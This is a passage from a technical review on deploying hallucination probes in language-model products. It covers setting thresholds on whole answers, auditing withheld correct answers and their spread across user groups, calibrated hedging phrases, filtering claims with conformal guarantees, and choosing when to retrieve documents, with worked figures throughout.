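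Obeso and colleagues conclude that the approach is impractical for real-world use because meaningfully reducing hallucinations means losing about half of the correct answers. This conclusion is fair for the questions they used, but those were very hard, and no model got even 30% of its attempts right. A model may recognise its correct answers more clearly on everyday questions, which would make the loss smaller. The test used only SimpleQA, so the size of the loss on easier questions is unknown.

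A later paper, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), preserved more of the content by letting the model keep, retract or correct a claim flagged by the probe and then continue the answer. It used the same family of long-answer prompts with Gemma-3-12B. With further training and a choice among 32 candidate corrections, the system reduced hallucinations by 58%, while the average number of checkable claims per answer fell only from 63.6 to 59.1.

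This is encouraging, but it isn't a direct improvement on the SimpleQA result. The number of claims doesn't show how many correct ones the model removed, and an answer with 60 claims can retain much more after a removal than an answer with one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on validation data, but in live generation at a fixed threshold it caught only 56% of hallucinated claims, and 15% of the claims it flagged were supported.

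### How false alarms add up

A rule that stops an answer when any token crosses the threshold gives a correct answer many chances to fail. If each of n independent checks has a probability q of raising a false alarm, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each independent check has a false alarm rate of q = 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, over ten checks and 92% over 50. To keep that chance at 5% over ten checks, each check would need a false alarm rate of about 0.5%.

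Real checks are not independent, because neighbouring tokens have related hidden states and their false alarms tend to occur together. If all ten alarms always coincided, the total false-alarm rate would stay at 5%. The total can't exceed 50%, the sum of the ten probabilities, however the alarms are related.

The problem is most serious for long answers. A system that wrongly flags 10% of supported claims would raise about five false alarms on average in an answer with 50 such claims. If the errors were independent, stopping at the first alarm would cut off more than 99% of these answers, even if everything in them was true. Similarly, a system that wrongly ends a conversation at 5% of turns would cut short about 40% of ten-turn conversations if the errors were independent.

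The training method of Obeso and colleagues partly accounts for this. During training, the loss gradually shifts towards using only the highest-scoring token in each entity, so every token in a supported entity has to score low. But by the end, the loss excludes words outside the labelled entities, and on SimpleQA a high score on one of those words could still prevent an answer.

The simplest remedy is to set the threshold on whole answers. The developer runs the monitor over complete held-out answers and records the highest risk score in each. To withhold about 10% of correct answers, the developer sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the maximum scores among the correct ones. This method doesn't require token scores to be independent, because each maximum already reflects how the scores within that answer are related. The threshold will be higher than one set on single tokens, so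 it will also miss more errors.

The held-out answers should be about as long as those in the product, because a longer answer has more chances to produce a high score. Length can also change how often the answers are wrong. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that asking two instruction-tuned models for answers that fit a 256-token limit reduced the share of answers containing hallucinations from 83.6% to 12.3% for one model and from 72.8% to 14.8% for the other. A threshold chosen on long answers could therefore be badly wrong for short ones.

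Another remedy is to check fewer tokens. On trivia questions, Obeso and colleagues scored only the words that gave the answer, so an introductory phrase could not trigger an alarm. If the system doesn't need to stop midway, a probe that judges the complete answer may also work better. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that hidden-state probes score lower when they locate each hallucinated token than when they judge a whole response.

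Token thresholds may also transfer poorly between datasets. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), the variant with the best AUROC did much worse on Gemma-4-26B when judged by F1, which combines precision and recall at one threshold. Its ranking was good, but the threshold chosen for it didn't suit other datasets. A developer should therefore repeat the whole-answer check for each kind of question the product handles.

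### Auditing withheld answers

False abstentions are hard to detect after release because user reports can reveal wrong answers but not correct answers that were withheld. The developer has to sample the withheld answers and have them graded.

If the system withheld a complete answer, the developer can grade it. If the system stopped partway or never began, the developer has to generate the answer with the monitor switched off, using the same model, prompt and documents. Doing this soon after the question arrives is better, because the correct answer or the available documents may change.

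A sample of abstentions gives only the mistaken share. The false-abstention rate also requires a sample of released answers, to estimate how many correct answers there were in total. Suppose a service receives 100,000 questions a week and withholds 45,000 answers. Graders find that 164 of 400 sampled abstentions (41%) and 375 of 400 sampled released answers (93.75%) were correct. The estimated numbers of correct answers are

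- withheld: 0.41 × 45,000 = 18,450
- released: 0.9375 × 55,000 = 51,563

The false-abstention rate is then 18,450 / (18,450 + 51,563), or 26%. The 95% interval, which accounts only for sampling error in the withheld group, is about 24% to 29%, precise enough for most decisions.

Grading errors distort this estimate too. Most withheld answers are wrong, so a grader that passes too many wrong answers will greatly exaggerate the loss. In the running example, a grader that passed one wrong answer in five would count 237 of the 450 withheld answers as correct instead of 184, raising the share of mistaken abstentions from 41% to 53%. A person who checked only the withheld answers that an automatic grader passed would catch these errors and have fewer answers to check than in the full sample.

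The graded sample also helps identify the causes of false abstentions. If many of them have scores just below the threshold, lowering it slightly may recover them. If their scores are very low, the probe is scoring those questions incorrectly, and lowering the threshold far enough to recover them would also let through many wrong answers.

### Which users bear the loss

Lost answers, like errors, can be concentrated in one group. Suppose 100 of the 700 correct answers in the running example are to questions in a second language, and the system withholds 60 of those and 124 of the 600 in the main language. The overall false-abstention rate is still 26%, but it is 60% in the second language and 21% in the main one.

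The audit should therefore report results by topic, language and user group. A random sample of 400 abstentions may include only a few from a small group, so the developer needs to sample each group separately. With about 100 withheld answers per group, the estimated share that were correct is accurate to within roughly ten percentage points. When combining the results, the developer must weight each group by its share of all abstentions.

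*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that abstaining can also widen accuracy gaps between groups while average accuracy improves. The survey *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) attributes the effect to spurious correlations, where a model relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer but doesn't determine it.

Suppose a model gets 50 of a group's 100 questions right, but a misleading feature gives many of its wrong answers high scores. If 40 answers score above the threshold and only 15 of them are correct, accuracy on the released answers falls from 50% to 37.5%, and the group loses 35 correct answers. Raising the threshold may reduce accuracy further and withhold more correct answers.

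The 2020 study found that abstention can work well when the model is equally accurate for every group before it abstains. The survey describes a training method that can narrow accuracy gaps, group distributionally robust optimisation, which concentrates on the group with the worst results. Most developers who add a probe can't retrain the language model this way, but before release they can compare each group's accuracy at full coverage. A large gap is a strong warning that abstention may work poorly for some groups.

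This research concerns classifiers rather than probes on language models, so the size of the effect may differ. It also focuses on the accuracy of released answers and doesn't settle how to treat groups that receive different coverage. The groups that lose more correct answers to abstention aren't always the ones that receive more wrong answers. Paganelli and colleagues found that a probe trained on English maths problems overestimated the model's chance of success in other languages. With a single threshold, speakers of those languages might get too few abstentions and more errors.

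### What users do after an abstention

Nahar and colleagues tested how people respond to abstentions by showing 599 participants 18 questions with prepared AI answers. Some participants saw no refusals, while others saw two or four. Half of the remaining answers were correct and half were false. Participants rated their satisfaction on a scale from 1 to 5.

Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false answers, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Refusals without an explanation had a satisfaction score of about 1.2. Explaining that the system had found too little or conflicting information raised the score to 1.91 when there were two refusals. When there were four, the score was 1.41, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

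The refusals also didn't improve trust in the other answers. Participants rated those answers about equally accurate whether or not the system sometimes refused. A developer therefore can't assume that users will see abstentions as a sign that the remaining answers are more reliable.

Participants judged set questions with nothing at stake, so the experiment measures displeasure, not whether people would stop using the model. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined real conversations, in which some students rewrote a refused request and others gave up. One student asked ChatGPT to compare two pages of a coloring book, was told that it couldn't see the images, replied with an insult and ended the conversation. The study concludes that even a well-worded refusal can reduce engagement as much as a wrong answer. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found that repeating the same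 refusal in emotionally and ethically sensitive conversations led users to escalate or stop interacting.

These refusals came from stated limitations or safety rules, so they are indirect evidence that users rephrase or leave when a probe withholds a correct answer. A service can test this by recording whether users ask again, switch to another source or end the session after an abstention, and comparing how often they do so after false and justified abstentions, as identified by an audit.

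### When losing correct answers is worth it

The main argument for accepting a high false-abstention rate is that a wrong answer can do much more harm than a missing one. User satisfaction is a poor measure of that harm. Nahar and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI persona invented answers to unanswerable questions, and users accepted them more than half the time. Users' dislike of refusals is a reason to penalize abstentions, but it doesn't make wrong answers less harmful.

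On SimpleQA, suppose a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns zero and an error loses c points. Llama-3.3-70B's utility per 100 questions is then about 21.2 − 54.9c without monitoring and 9.6 − 9.5c with it. Monitoring loses 55% of the correct answers, but it still gives higher utility when c is more than about a quarter of a point, so the loss is often justified.

But once the penalty for an error is slightly larger than the reward for a correct answer, the monitored system has negative utility too, and abstaining on every question would be better. If the penalty is three times the reward, monitoring reduces the loss from about 143 points to 19. Breaking even would require 75% accuracy, and only 50% of the released answers were correct.

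## Hedging an answer instead of withholding it

A hedged answer gives the user the information with a warning that it may be wrong. Because abstaining can lose a large share of a model's correct answers, a developer may prefer to hedge the answers that score just below the threshold. This works only if the wording of the warning matches the real chance of error and users act on the warning.

### Four forms of hedge

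When the score for the whole answer is below a cut-off, the system adds a general caveat, such as "I'm not certain about this, so please check it." The user learns that the answer is worth checking but not which part. The caveat is quick to read, but it helps only if most answers don't carry it. In the running example, a system that answers the top three bands releases 750 answers, 104 of them wrong. If all 750 carry the caveat, a user who checks each one finds an error 14% of the time. If only the 200 answers in band 3 carry it, 35% of checks find an error. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same objection to uniform hedging.

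A stated probability, such as "I'm about 65% confident that it was 1924", lets users decide whether the answer is reliable enough for their purpose. Someone settling a friendly argument can accept 65%, while someone writing an obituary should look the date up. The number has to come from a calibrated score, and it can look more exact than it is. For example, the 65% for band 3 has a 95% interval of about 58% to 72%.

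A visible mark, such as a highlight, shows which passage is doubtful. Marking text this way requires a score for each name, date or claim, which token-level probes can provide. The user can then check one date instead of a whole paragraph. But false alarms waste time, and unmarked text may look verified. The best token-level probes described earlier missed about 30% of invented details while wrongly flagging 10% of genuine ones.

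A vaguer claim, such as "in the 1920s" instead of "in 1924", is more likely to be true. The system can write several versions, score each one and give the most specific version that meets the threshold. If the threshold is 0.75 and the scores are 0.65 for "in 1924", 0.88 for "in the 1920s" and 0.99 for "in the twentieth century", the system answers "in the 1920s". Each version needs its own score, because the score for "in 1924" gives only a lower limit on the probability of "in the 1920s". The vaguer answer is enough for a reader who wants to know a building's period, but not for a form that asks for the year.

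### From a score to a phrase

The developer first calibrates the scores, then divides them into bands. The best boundaries depend on how much a hedge reduces the value of a correct answer and the harm of a wrong one. As before, suppose a plain correct answer earns 1 point, a plain error loses 3 and an abstention earns 0. Suppose also that a hedged correct answer earns 0.7, because the user has to check it, and a hedged error loses 1, because many users catch it. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average values are

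- plain answer: p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
- hedged answer: 0.7p − (1 − p) = 1.7p − 1
- abstention: 0.

Hedging beats abstaining when p is above 1/1.7, or 0.59. A plain answer beats a hedged one when p is above 2/2.3, or 0.87.

Next, the developer attaches a phrase to each band. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a prompt that pairs phrases with probabilities, such as "almost certain" (0.92), "highly likely" (0.87), "probably" (0.69), "about even" (0.51) and "unlikely" (0.21). In band 3, 65% of the answers are correct, so "probably" is a reasonable match.

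| Calibrated score | Held-out questions | Share correct | What the system writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 or higher | 550 | 94% | "The bridge opened in 1924." |
| 0.59 to 0.87 | 200 | 65% | "The bridge probably opened in 1924." |
| Below 0.59 | 250 | 22% | "I don't know when the bridge opened." |

The last step is to check the phrases on new labelled questions. If 130 of 200 new "probably" answers are correct, the interval of 58% to 72% includes 69%, so the phrase fits. If only 100 are correct, the developer should change the phrase to "about even" or raise the lower boundary. Plain answers need the same check, because they sound close to certain and 6% of those in the example are wrong.

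The probabilities attached to the phrases should come from the product's own readers where possible. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a cheaper method, which gives several language models a list of phrases that people have rated and asks them to rate how confident a new sentence sounds from 0 to 100. Such ratings only approximate people's judgments. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested a language-model judge on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of 0.67 with people's ratings of the phrases.

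It is also better to use a few phrases with clearly different meanings. The same prompt assigns 0.68 to "probable" and 0.71 to "likely", but telling a 68% success rate from a 71% one would take nearly 1,900 answers with each phrase.

### Letting the model choose its own words

A simpler approach is to tell the model to hedge when it is unsure. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, tested whether the resulting wording matches the model's confidence. They sampled 20 more answers to each question and defined confidence as the share that didn't contradict the original answer. They defined decisiveness as the probability that a reader would give the claim from its wording alone, as estimated by another language model. For an answer with one claim,

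faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

If 12 of the 20 samples agree with a claim, confidence is 0.6. A flat statement of the claim has a decisiveness of 1 and a faithfulness of 0.6. Adding "probably" lowers decisiveness to about 0.69 and raises faithfulness to 0.91. To compare models, Yona and colleagues averaged faithfulness over ten confidence ranges, giving each range equal weight.

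Five Gemini and GPT models answered two sets of factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored 0.52 to 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra reached on questions about obscure subjects. It scored only 0.59 on questions from real web searches.

Yona and colleagues (2024) treat 0.5 as the baseline score for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence. A model that always sounds certain does score 0.5, but one that attached "about even" to every answer would score 0.75 by the same formula, higher than any of their results. A model can therefore score better by hedging more often, even if it doesn't hedge the right answers. In their plots of individual answers, decisiveness is only weakly related to confidence, which is stronger evidence than the scores that the models hedge poorly.

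Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and 10 datasets. Average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without a request to hedge, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best simple prompt for each dataset. In their own method, one language model writes instructions that encourage another to reflect on its confidence. They report improvements of up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers in 83% of comparisons.

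A model's hedging phrases don't have stable meanings. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measured the average confidence behind each phrase for 13 models on 11 datasets. When they used that average to predict confidence on new questions, the mean error was 0.08 to 0.16 on the same dataset and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets, depending on the model. So a developer who tests "probably" on trivia should test it again on medical questions.

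The models mainly distinguished hedged sentences from unhedged ones. For Qwen3-32B, rankings of phrases by confidence from different datasets had an average correlation of 0.88, but this fell to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences.

Context may also affect whether a model expresses uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites work by Jackson and colleagues in which models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was more severe or the user sounded anxious. Hedges are especially useful in those cases, so it is safer for software to choose the hedging phrase from a score than to leave the choice to the model.

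All these faithfulness results measure confidence by agreement between samples, not by probe scores, and their target differs from a correctness probe's. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20 times, it is being faithful when it states that answer confidently. Yona and colleagues (2026) call these errors "honest mistakes" that only more knowledge can fix. A correctness probe may catch some of them, as it did in the tests by Phillips and colleagues. A developer using such a probe should check each hedging phrase against how often the answers given with it are correct, not against the model's self-consistency.

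### Steering how certain the model sounds

A developer can also change how much a model hedges by editing its hidden states. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, collected questions that a model answered with strong hedges and others that it answered confidently. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states at the last question token for each group, subtracted the confident group's average from the hedged group's, and scaled the resulting direction to length 1. Adding this direction to the hidden states made the model hedge more, and subtracting it made the model hedge less. A direction found on one set of trivia questions also worked on two others.

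Ji and colleagues used the direction when an answer seemed likely to be wrong and sounded more certain than it should. They set the strength of the push to the gap between the semantic entropy of sampled answers and the uncertainty expressed in the model's wording. The table gives shares of all questions, averaged over three question sets. The original models almost never hedged, so they stated nearly all their wrong answers confidently.

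| Model | Confident errors | Hedged errors after steering | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4% → 22.3% | 3.4% | 48.5% → 46.4% | 19.1% → 27.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9% → 29.1% | 6.3% | 45.3% → 43.4% | 7.8% → 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1% → 34.6% | 8.5% | 35.7% → 34.9% | 16.2% → 22.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7% → 23.5% | 3.5% | 64.1% → 62.9% | 6.1% → 10.1% |

Confident errors fell for every model, but much of the reduction came from refusals. Errors that the model still made but now hedged accounted for only about a third of the reduction for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, and more than half for the other two models.

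Ji and colleagues also tested a version with probes that predicted semantic entropy and verbal uncertainty rather than correctness. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut confident errors from 32.4% to 26.8% on average, a little over half the reduction from sampling. A crude control, which pushed the hidden states in a random direction and used sampling to set the strength, cut them to 28.0%. The probe version was only slightly better than the control on average, and it did worse on two of the three question sets.

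### Training on what readers conclude

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) judge hedges by their effect on readers. They call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

One method trains Llama 2 7B in two stages to state how confident it is in its claims. In the first stage, researchers sample several paragraphs on each topic and have another model combine them into one, with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared. They then fine-tune Llama on these summaries. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the logarithm of the probability that a simulated reader assigns to the correct answer. The reward is −0.11 if that probability is 90% and −3.0 if it is 5%. The average reward is highest when the reader's probabilities match the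 true ones, so the model gains nothing by exaggerating its confidence.

On trivia questions, both human and simulated readers made better-calibrated forecasts from this model's text than from the text of a version trained only for factual accuracy. The forecasts were also at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the improvement also held on science and biomedical questions. The confidence statements came from sampling and training, not from a probe.

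These results show that text can convey useful probabilities to a reader who relies on it. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond in ordinary use. The text can also be tiring to read. In one sample biography of a racing-car designer, six of the seven sentences express confidence or doubt.

### Removing or weakening claims with a guarantee

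A long answer often contains both reliable and doubtful claims. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split each answer into claims, score them, remove those below a threshold and merge the rest. They set the threshold so that the claims left in a new answer are all correct with a chosen probability, on average over calibration samples.

For each labelled answer, the method finds the lowest threshold for which all the remaining claims are correct, both at that threshold and at every stricter one. Suppose an answer has true claims scored 0.95, 0.80 and 0.50 and a false one scored 0.60. The threshold has to be just above 0.60, which also removes the true claim at 0.50. With n labelled answers and an allowed failure rate α, the method sorts these thresholds from lowest to highest and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. With 50 answers and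 α = 0.2, that is the 41st.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on answers from GPT-4, using 50 hand-labelled examples from each of three datasets. Their best practical score was the number of times a claim appeared in five more sampled answers, not a probe score. The share of biographies with no unsupported claims rose from about 25% to 80% when the system kept about half the claims. On questions from web searches, the share of fully correct answers rose by about 15 percentage points when the system removed a quarter of the claims. On maths problems, a similar gain required removing only about 10%.

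The guarantee doesn't measure usefulness, because an empty answer counts as correct. Removing claims can also hide uncertainty. In one example, GPT-4's answer listed several people named John Estes and included a warning that it needed more information to identify the right one. The filtered answer described only a blues musician and dropped the warning. Everything left was correct, but it could mislead a user asking about another John Estes. A system that removes claims should therefore tell users it has done so and keep any warning about ambiguity.

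The system can use the same mathematics to weaken a claim instead of removing it. Mohri and Hashimoto illustrate this with increasingly general answers about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, but in their experiments they only remove claims.

Yona and colleagues (2024) tested a prompt that asked for less specific answers when the model was unsure of the details. Faithfulness stayed between 0.51 and 0.54, but this measure couldn't have shown the main benefit of vaguer claims, which is being right more often, because a model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5 whether or not its accuracy improves. Band and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of this benefit. They attribute part of their accuracy gain on biographies to less precise claims that were still correct. Accuracy alone can therefore reward vague answers, so a fair comparison also has to measure how much detail remains.

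### Whether hedging is better than abstaining

The main argument for hedging is that a system can give doubtful answers with a warning instead of withholding them, which keeps the correct ones. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues (2026), a model with a 25% error rate and a confidence score with an AUROC of 0.71 had to discard 52% of its correct answers to reduce the error rate to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it had to discard about 28%. Yona and colleagues doubt that better probes will remove this trade-off, partly because probes for truthfulness often transfer poorly to new data.

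In the running example, hedging the answers in band 3 instead of withholding them lowers the false-abstention rate from 26% to 8% but gives users 70 more wrong answers. Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, which excludes suitably hedged errors, but a wrong drug dose can still cause harm even if the answer says "probably". If hedged answers count towards selective risk, including band 3 would also exceed a promised 10% error limit.

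The value of hedging depends on how many users heed the warning. With the values used above, hedging band 3 earns 0.7 × 130 − 70 = 21 points if everyone does. If everyone ignores it, the answers have the same effect as plain ones and lose 80 points. Hedging therefore beats abstaining only if more than about 79% of users heed it.

A user study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yona and colleagues (2024), suggests that expressing uncertainty in words can reduce overreliance on language models. The human preference for hedged answers in *MetaFaith* is weaker evidence that hedging changes what users do, because people may like a caveat without acting on it.

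Yona and colleagues (2026) argue that a system can mark a single date or line of code as uncertain without interrupting the rest of the answer. This is their response to the common objection that users prefer decisive answers and find constant hedging irritating. A developer can test whether these hedges help by randomly showing some users the hedge and others the same answer without it, then comparing how often each group checks or relies on wrong answers. The test should run long enough to show whether users start ignoring the hedge after seeing it many times.

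## Retrieving documents or passing the question to a stronger system

Retrieving documents or passing the question to a stronger model can make the answer more likely to be right, while a hedge only warns the user that the answer is doubtful. Either option takes more time and computation than answering directly. A system that can retrieve or escalate needs two thresholds on the probe score. It answers when the score is above the higher threshold, retrieves or escalates when the score is between the two, and abstains when the score is below the lower one.

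### Two thresholds

As before, suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 3 and an abstention earns 0. Retrieval costs 0.1 points, which covers the search, the extra text the model has to read and the user's wait. If the model has probability p of being right from memory and r of being right with documents, the average values are

- answer from memory: 4p − 3
- retrieve, then answer: 4r − 3.1
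- abstain: 0.

Retrieving is better than abstaining when r is above 3.1/4, or 0.775. It is better than answering from memory when the gain, r − p, is above 0.1/4, or 0.025.

Suppose r = 0.5 + 0.4p. Then r reaches 0.775 when p is about 0.69, and the gain falls to 0.025 when p is about 0.79. The system should therefore abstain when p is below 0.69, retrieve when it is between 0.69 and 0.79, and answer from memory when it is higher.

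This middle range is narrow, and none of the five bands in the running example falls inside it. Band 3 comes closest, because retrieval would raise its accuracy from 65% to 76%, just short of the 77.5% needed. At p = 0.75, where answering and abstaining are equally good, retrieval adds 0.2 points before the retrieval penalty is subtracted. If that penalty is more than 0.2, the middle range disappears and the system should never retrieve.

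The lower threshold exists only because accuracy after retrieval is lowest on the hardest questions. Retrieval adds the most accuracy on those questions, raising band 5 from 9% to about 54%, but 54% is still far too low when an error loses 3 points. If r were 0.85 for every question, retrieving would always be worth 0.3 points and the system would never abstain. It would answer from memory when p was above 0.825 and retrieve otherwise. In the running example, it would answer the top two bands from memory and retrieve for the other 450 questions, which would raise total utility from 414 to 549. Retrieving for all 1,000 questions would give only 300.

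The right policy therefore depends on the gain from retrieval, but a probe trained on answers from memory estimates only p. Questions with the same p can have very different gains. A model may be equally unlikely to know the name of a small town's mayor and what two people said in an unrecorded conversation, but a search can find only the mayor's name.

To estimate r, a developer can run the labelled questions again with documents and record the share of correct answers in each score band. For a finer estimate, the developer can train a second probe on the same question states to predict whether the answer with documents will be correct. The system then calculates all three values for each question and picks the highest.

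### When documents help and when they harm

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, measured the gain from retrieval by having two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, answer questions with and without retrieved passages. They call a change from a wrong answer to a right one a rescue, and the reverse a harm. In some tests, each question came with a small pool of passages that usually contained the answer, while in others the system had to search 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table shows five of their seven settings, with rescues and harms as shares of all questions.

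| Questions, model and source | Correct from memory | Correct with five passages | Rescued | Harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pools | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7% | 32.3% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8% | 34.6% | 12.3% | 12.5% |

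When given Wikipedia passages, the 8B model got about a quarter of the trivia questions it had answered correctly from memory wrong. The 32B model would have done better on the trivia questions if it had never retrieved.

The rescue and harm rates limit how much any score can improve accuracy. A perfect chooser is right whenever either answer is right, so its accuracy is the accuracy from memory plus the rescue rate, which equals the accuracy with passages plus the harm rate. Its gain over the better of "never retrieve" and "always retrieve" is the smaller of the two rates. For the 8B model on TriviaQA, that gain is 3.7 points with the pools and 13.2 with Wikipedia. When retrieval rarely harms an answer, a developer who is able to retrieve every time has little to gain from a threshold.

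Dong and colleagues measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the model's answer from memory. Among questions where adding one passage changed whether the answer was correct, they tested whether low confidence identified the ones where the passage corrected a wrong answer. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.74 across the seven settings. For the step from one passage to five, it was only 0.44 to 0.58, about the same as guessing. Confidence can therefore help decide whether to retrieve, but not how many passages to retrieve.

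On Wikipedia, the search engine's similarity scores also predicted the benefit of the first passage, with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.76, at least about as well as the model's confidence did. These scores are available only after a search, but in these tests a search for one passage took 18 milliseconds, far less than generating an answer. A system could therefore search every time and then decide whether to show the model the passage.

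### Comparing with simple policies

Adaptive retrieval compares well with a system that always reads five passages, but a developer could also have the system read only one or two passages for every question, or retrieve for a random share of questions. Dong and colleagues therefore compared the threshold policy with the best of these alternatives under the same limit on passages per question.

When the limit was half a passage on average, the threshold policy gave passages to the questions that needed them most and was more accurate in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a limit of two passages, it gained 5.1 points for the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia and 3.5 for the 32B model on Natural Questions with Wikipedia. In the other settings it gained at most 1.1 points. The 3.5-point gain shrank to 0.6 when only exact matches with the reference answer counted as correct, because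 the 32B model gives longer answers when it reads passages.

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) uses a similar control in 18 pairings of dataset and model. The control retrieves for as many questions as the adaptive method, but picks them without regard to confidence. A developer can run this check on any probe, and if the probe doesn't beat the control, its scores aren't picking out the right questions.

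The best policy can be hard to identify from a small labelled sample. Dong and colleagues simulated a developer who labels 400 questions and picks the fastest policy whose accuracy is within one point of the best fixed policy's. With the TriviaQA and Natural Questions pools, the developer almost always picked the same policy as they would have with all the data. With the 8B model on TriviaQA and Wikipedia, where several policies were nearly tied, the two choices matched only 17% of the time, and 56% of the developer's choices lost more than a point of accuracy on the remaining questions. Requiring a lower confidence bound on the accuracy difference to stay within one point cut the 56% to 10%.

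### Total cost and latency

Counting only retrieved passages leaves out the time needed to compute the score. The method in *Know Before You Fetch* has to generate an answer from memory for every question, even when it then retrieves passages and answers again. For the 8B model on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, Dong and colleagues estimate that this first answer takes 107 milliseconds on average, while retrieving one passage and answering takes 132. The threshold policy is therefore faster than always reading one passage only if it skips retrieval for more than 81% of questions (107/132). Always reading five passages takes 201 milliseconds, so the policy is faster than that if it skips retrieval for more than 53% of questions.

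At equal latency, the threshold policy did worse than the simple policies in all three pool settings. It still did better than them in three of the four Wikipedia settings, by 1.0 to 4.4 points with a limit of two passages. In those three settings, it skipped retrieval for at least 60% of questions.

A probe that reads only the question would avoid that first answer whenever the system retrieves. Suppose that reading the question takes 27 milliseconds, about the time the 8B model needs to generate one token. If the system skips retrieval for a share s of questions, its average latency against the one-passage policy is

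107s + (27 + 132)(1 − s).

This is below 132 when s is above 52%, instead of 81%. Against five passages, the threshold falls from 53% to 22%. The calculation assumes that the probe selects questions as well as a score based on a complete answer does, which Dong and colleagues didn't test. Early scores are usually weaker, so worse decisions may cancel part of the saving.

A broader comparison also favours simple methods over elaborate ones. Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?*, tested 35 adaptive methods with Llama-3.1-8B on six datasets of 500 questions each. On TriviaQA, the model got 63.6% right without retrieval and 61.0% when it always retrieved. A threshold on the entropy of its token probabilities reached 65.0% while retrieving for only 22% of questions. On Natural Questions, a threshold on the similarity of sampled answers reached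 51.2% while retrieving for 58% of questions. Always retrieving reached 49.6%, only eight fewer correct answers. On the other four datasets, the five best simple measures retrieved at least 90% of the time, and their accuracy was within about a percentage point of always retrieving.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that thresholds on uncertainty beat constant retrieval in both accuracy and efficiency. The efficiency claim holds only if a search takes much more time or compute than a model call. On Natural Questions, the similarity method saves 0.42 searches per question but needs 1.6 model calls instead of one. The 1.6 figure is one call plus the retrieval rate, so it seems to leave out the extra answers the method has to sample, which would make the true number higher.

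One of the 35 methods, SeaKR, reads the model's internal states and was good at recognising which simple questions the model could answer from memory. But on Natural Questions it got only 40.6% right, 9 points below always retrieving, and averaged 14.6 model calls and one search per question. It did slightly better than always retrieving on the three datasets whose questions require several facts, but needed about 10 to 12 model calls per question. SeaKR also uses its uncertainty score to choose among retrieved passages, so these results are not a clean test of a linear probe that decides once whether to retrieve.

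### Scoring the answer again after retrieval

Once the documents are in the context, the first score is out of date, because it estimated whether the model's answer from memory would be right. The model will now write a new answer using the documents, which may supply a missing fact or lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. The system therefore has to score the new answer before deciding whether to release it.

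A good second score can also change the first decision. Take questions with p = 0.3. Under the formula above, 62% of the answers are right after retrieval, so a system that answers them all loses 0.62 points per question. But suppose that the search finds a useful document for 60% of these questions, and the model then gets 95% right, compared with 12.5% on the rest. Accuracy is still 62% overall. If the second score separates the two groups, the system can answer the first and abstain on the second, which earns

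0.6 × (4 × 0.95 − 3) − 0.1 = 0.38 points

per question. The lower threshold of 0.69 therefore applies only to a system that has to answer after retrieving. No real score separates the groups perfectly, but even a moderately good one makes retrieval worthwhile on some questions below 0.69.

The original probe was trained on hidden states from prompts without documents, so the developer needs to label answers given with documents, then retrain the probe or at least check its calibration on them. The threshold for the second score should be set using questions sent to retrieval after the first score, since they are harder than average. Any promise about the error rate has to cover all the answers users receive, whichever route produced them.

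### Choosing between memory, documents and abstention

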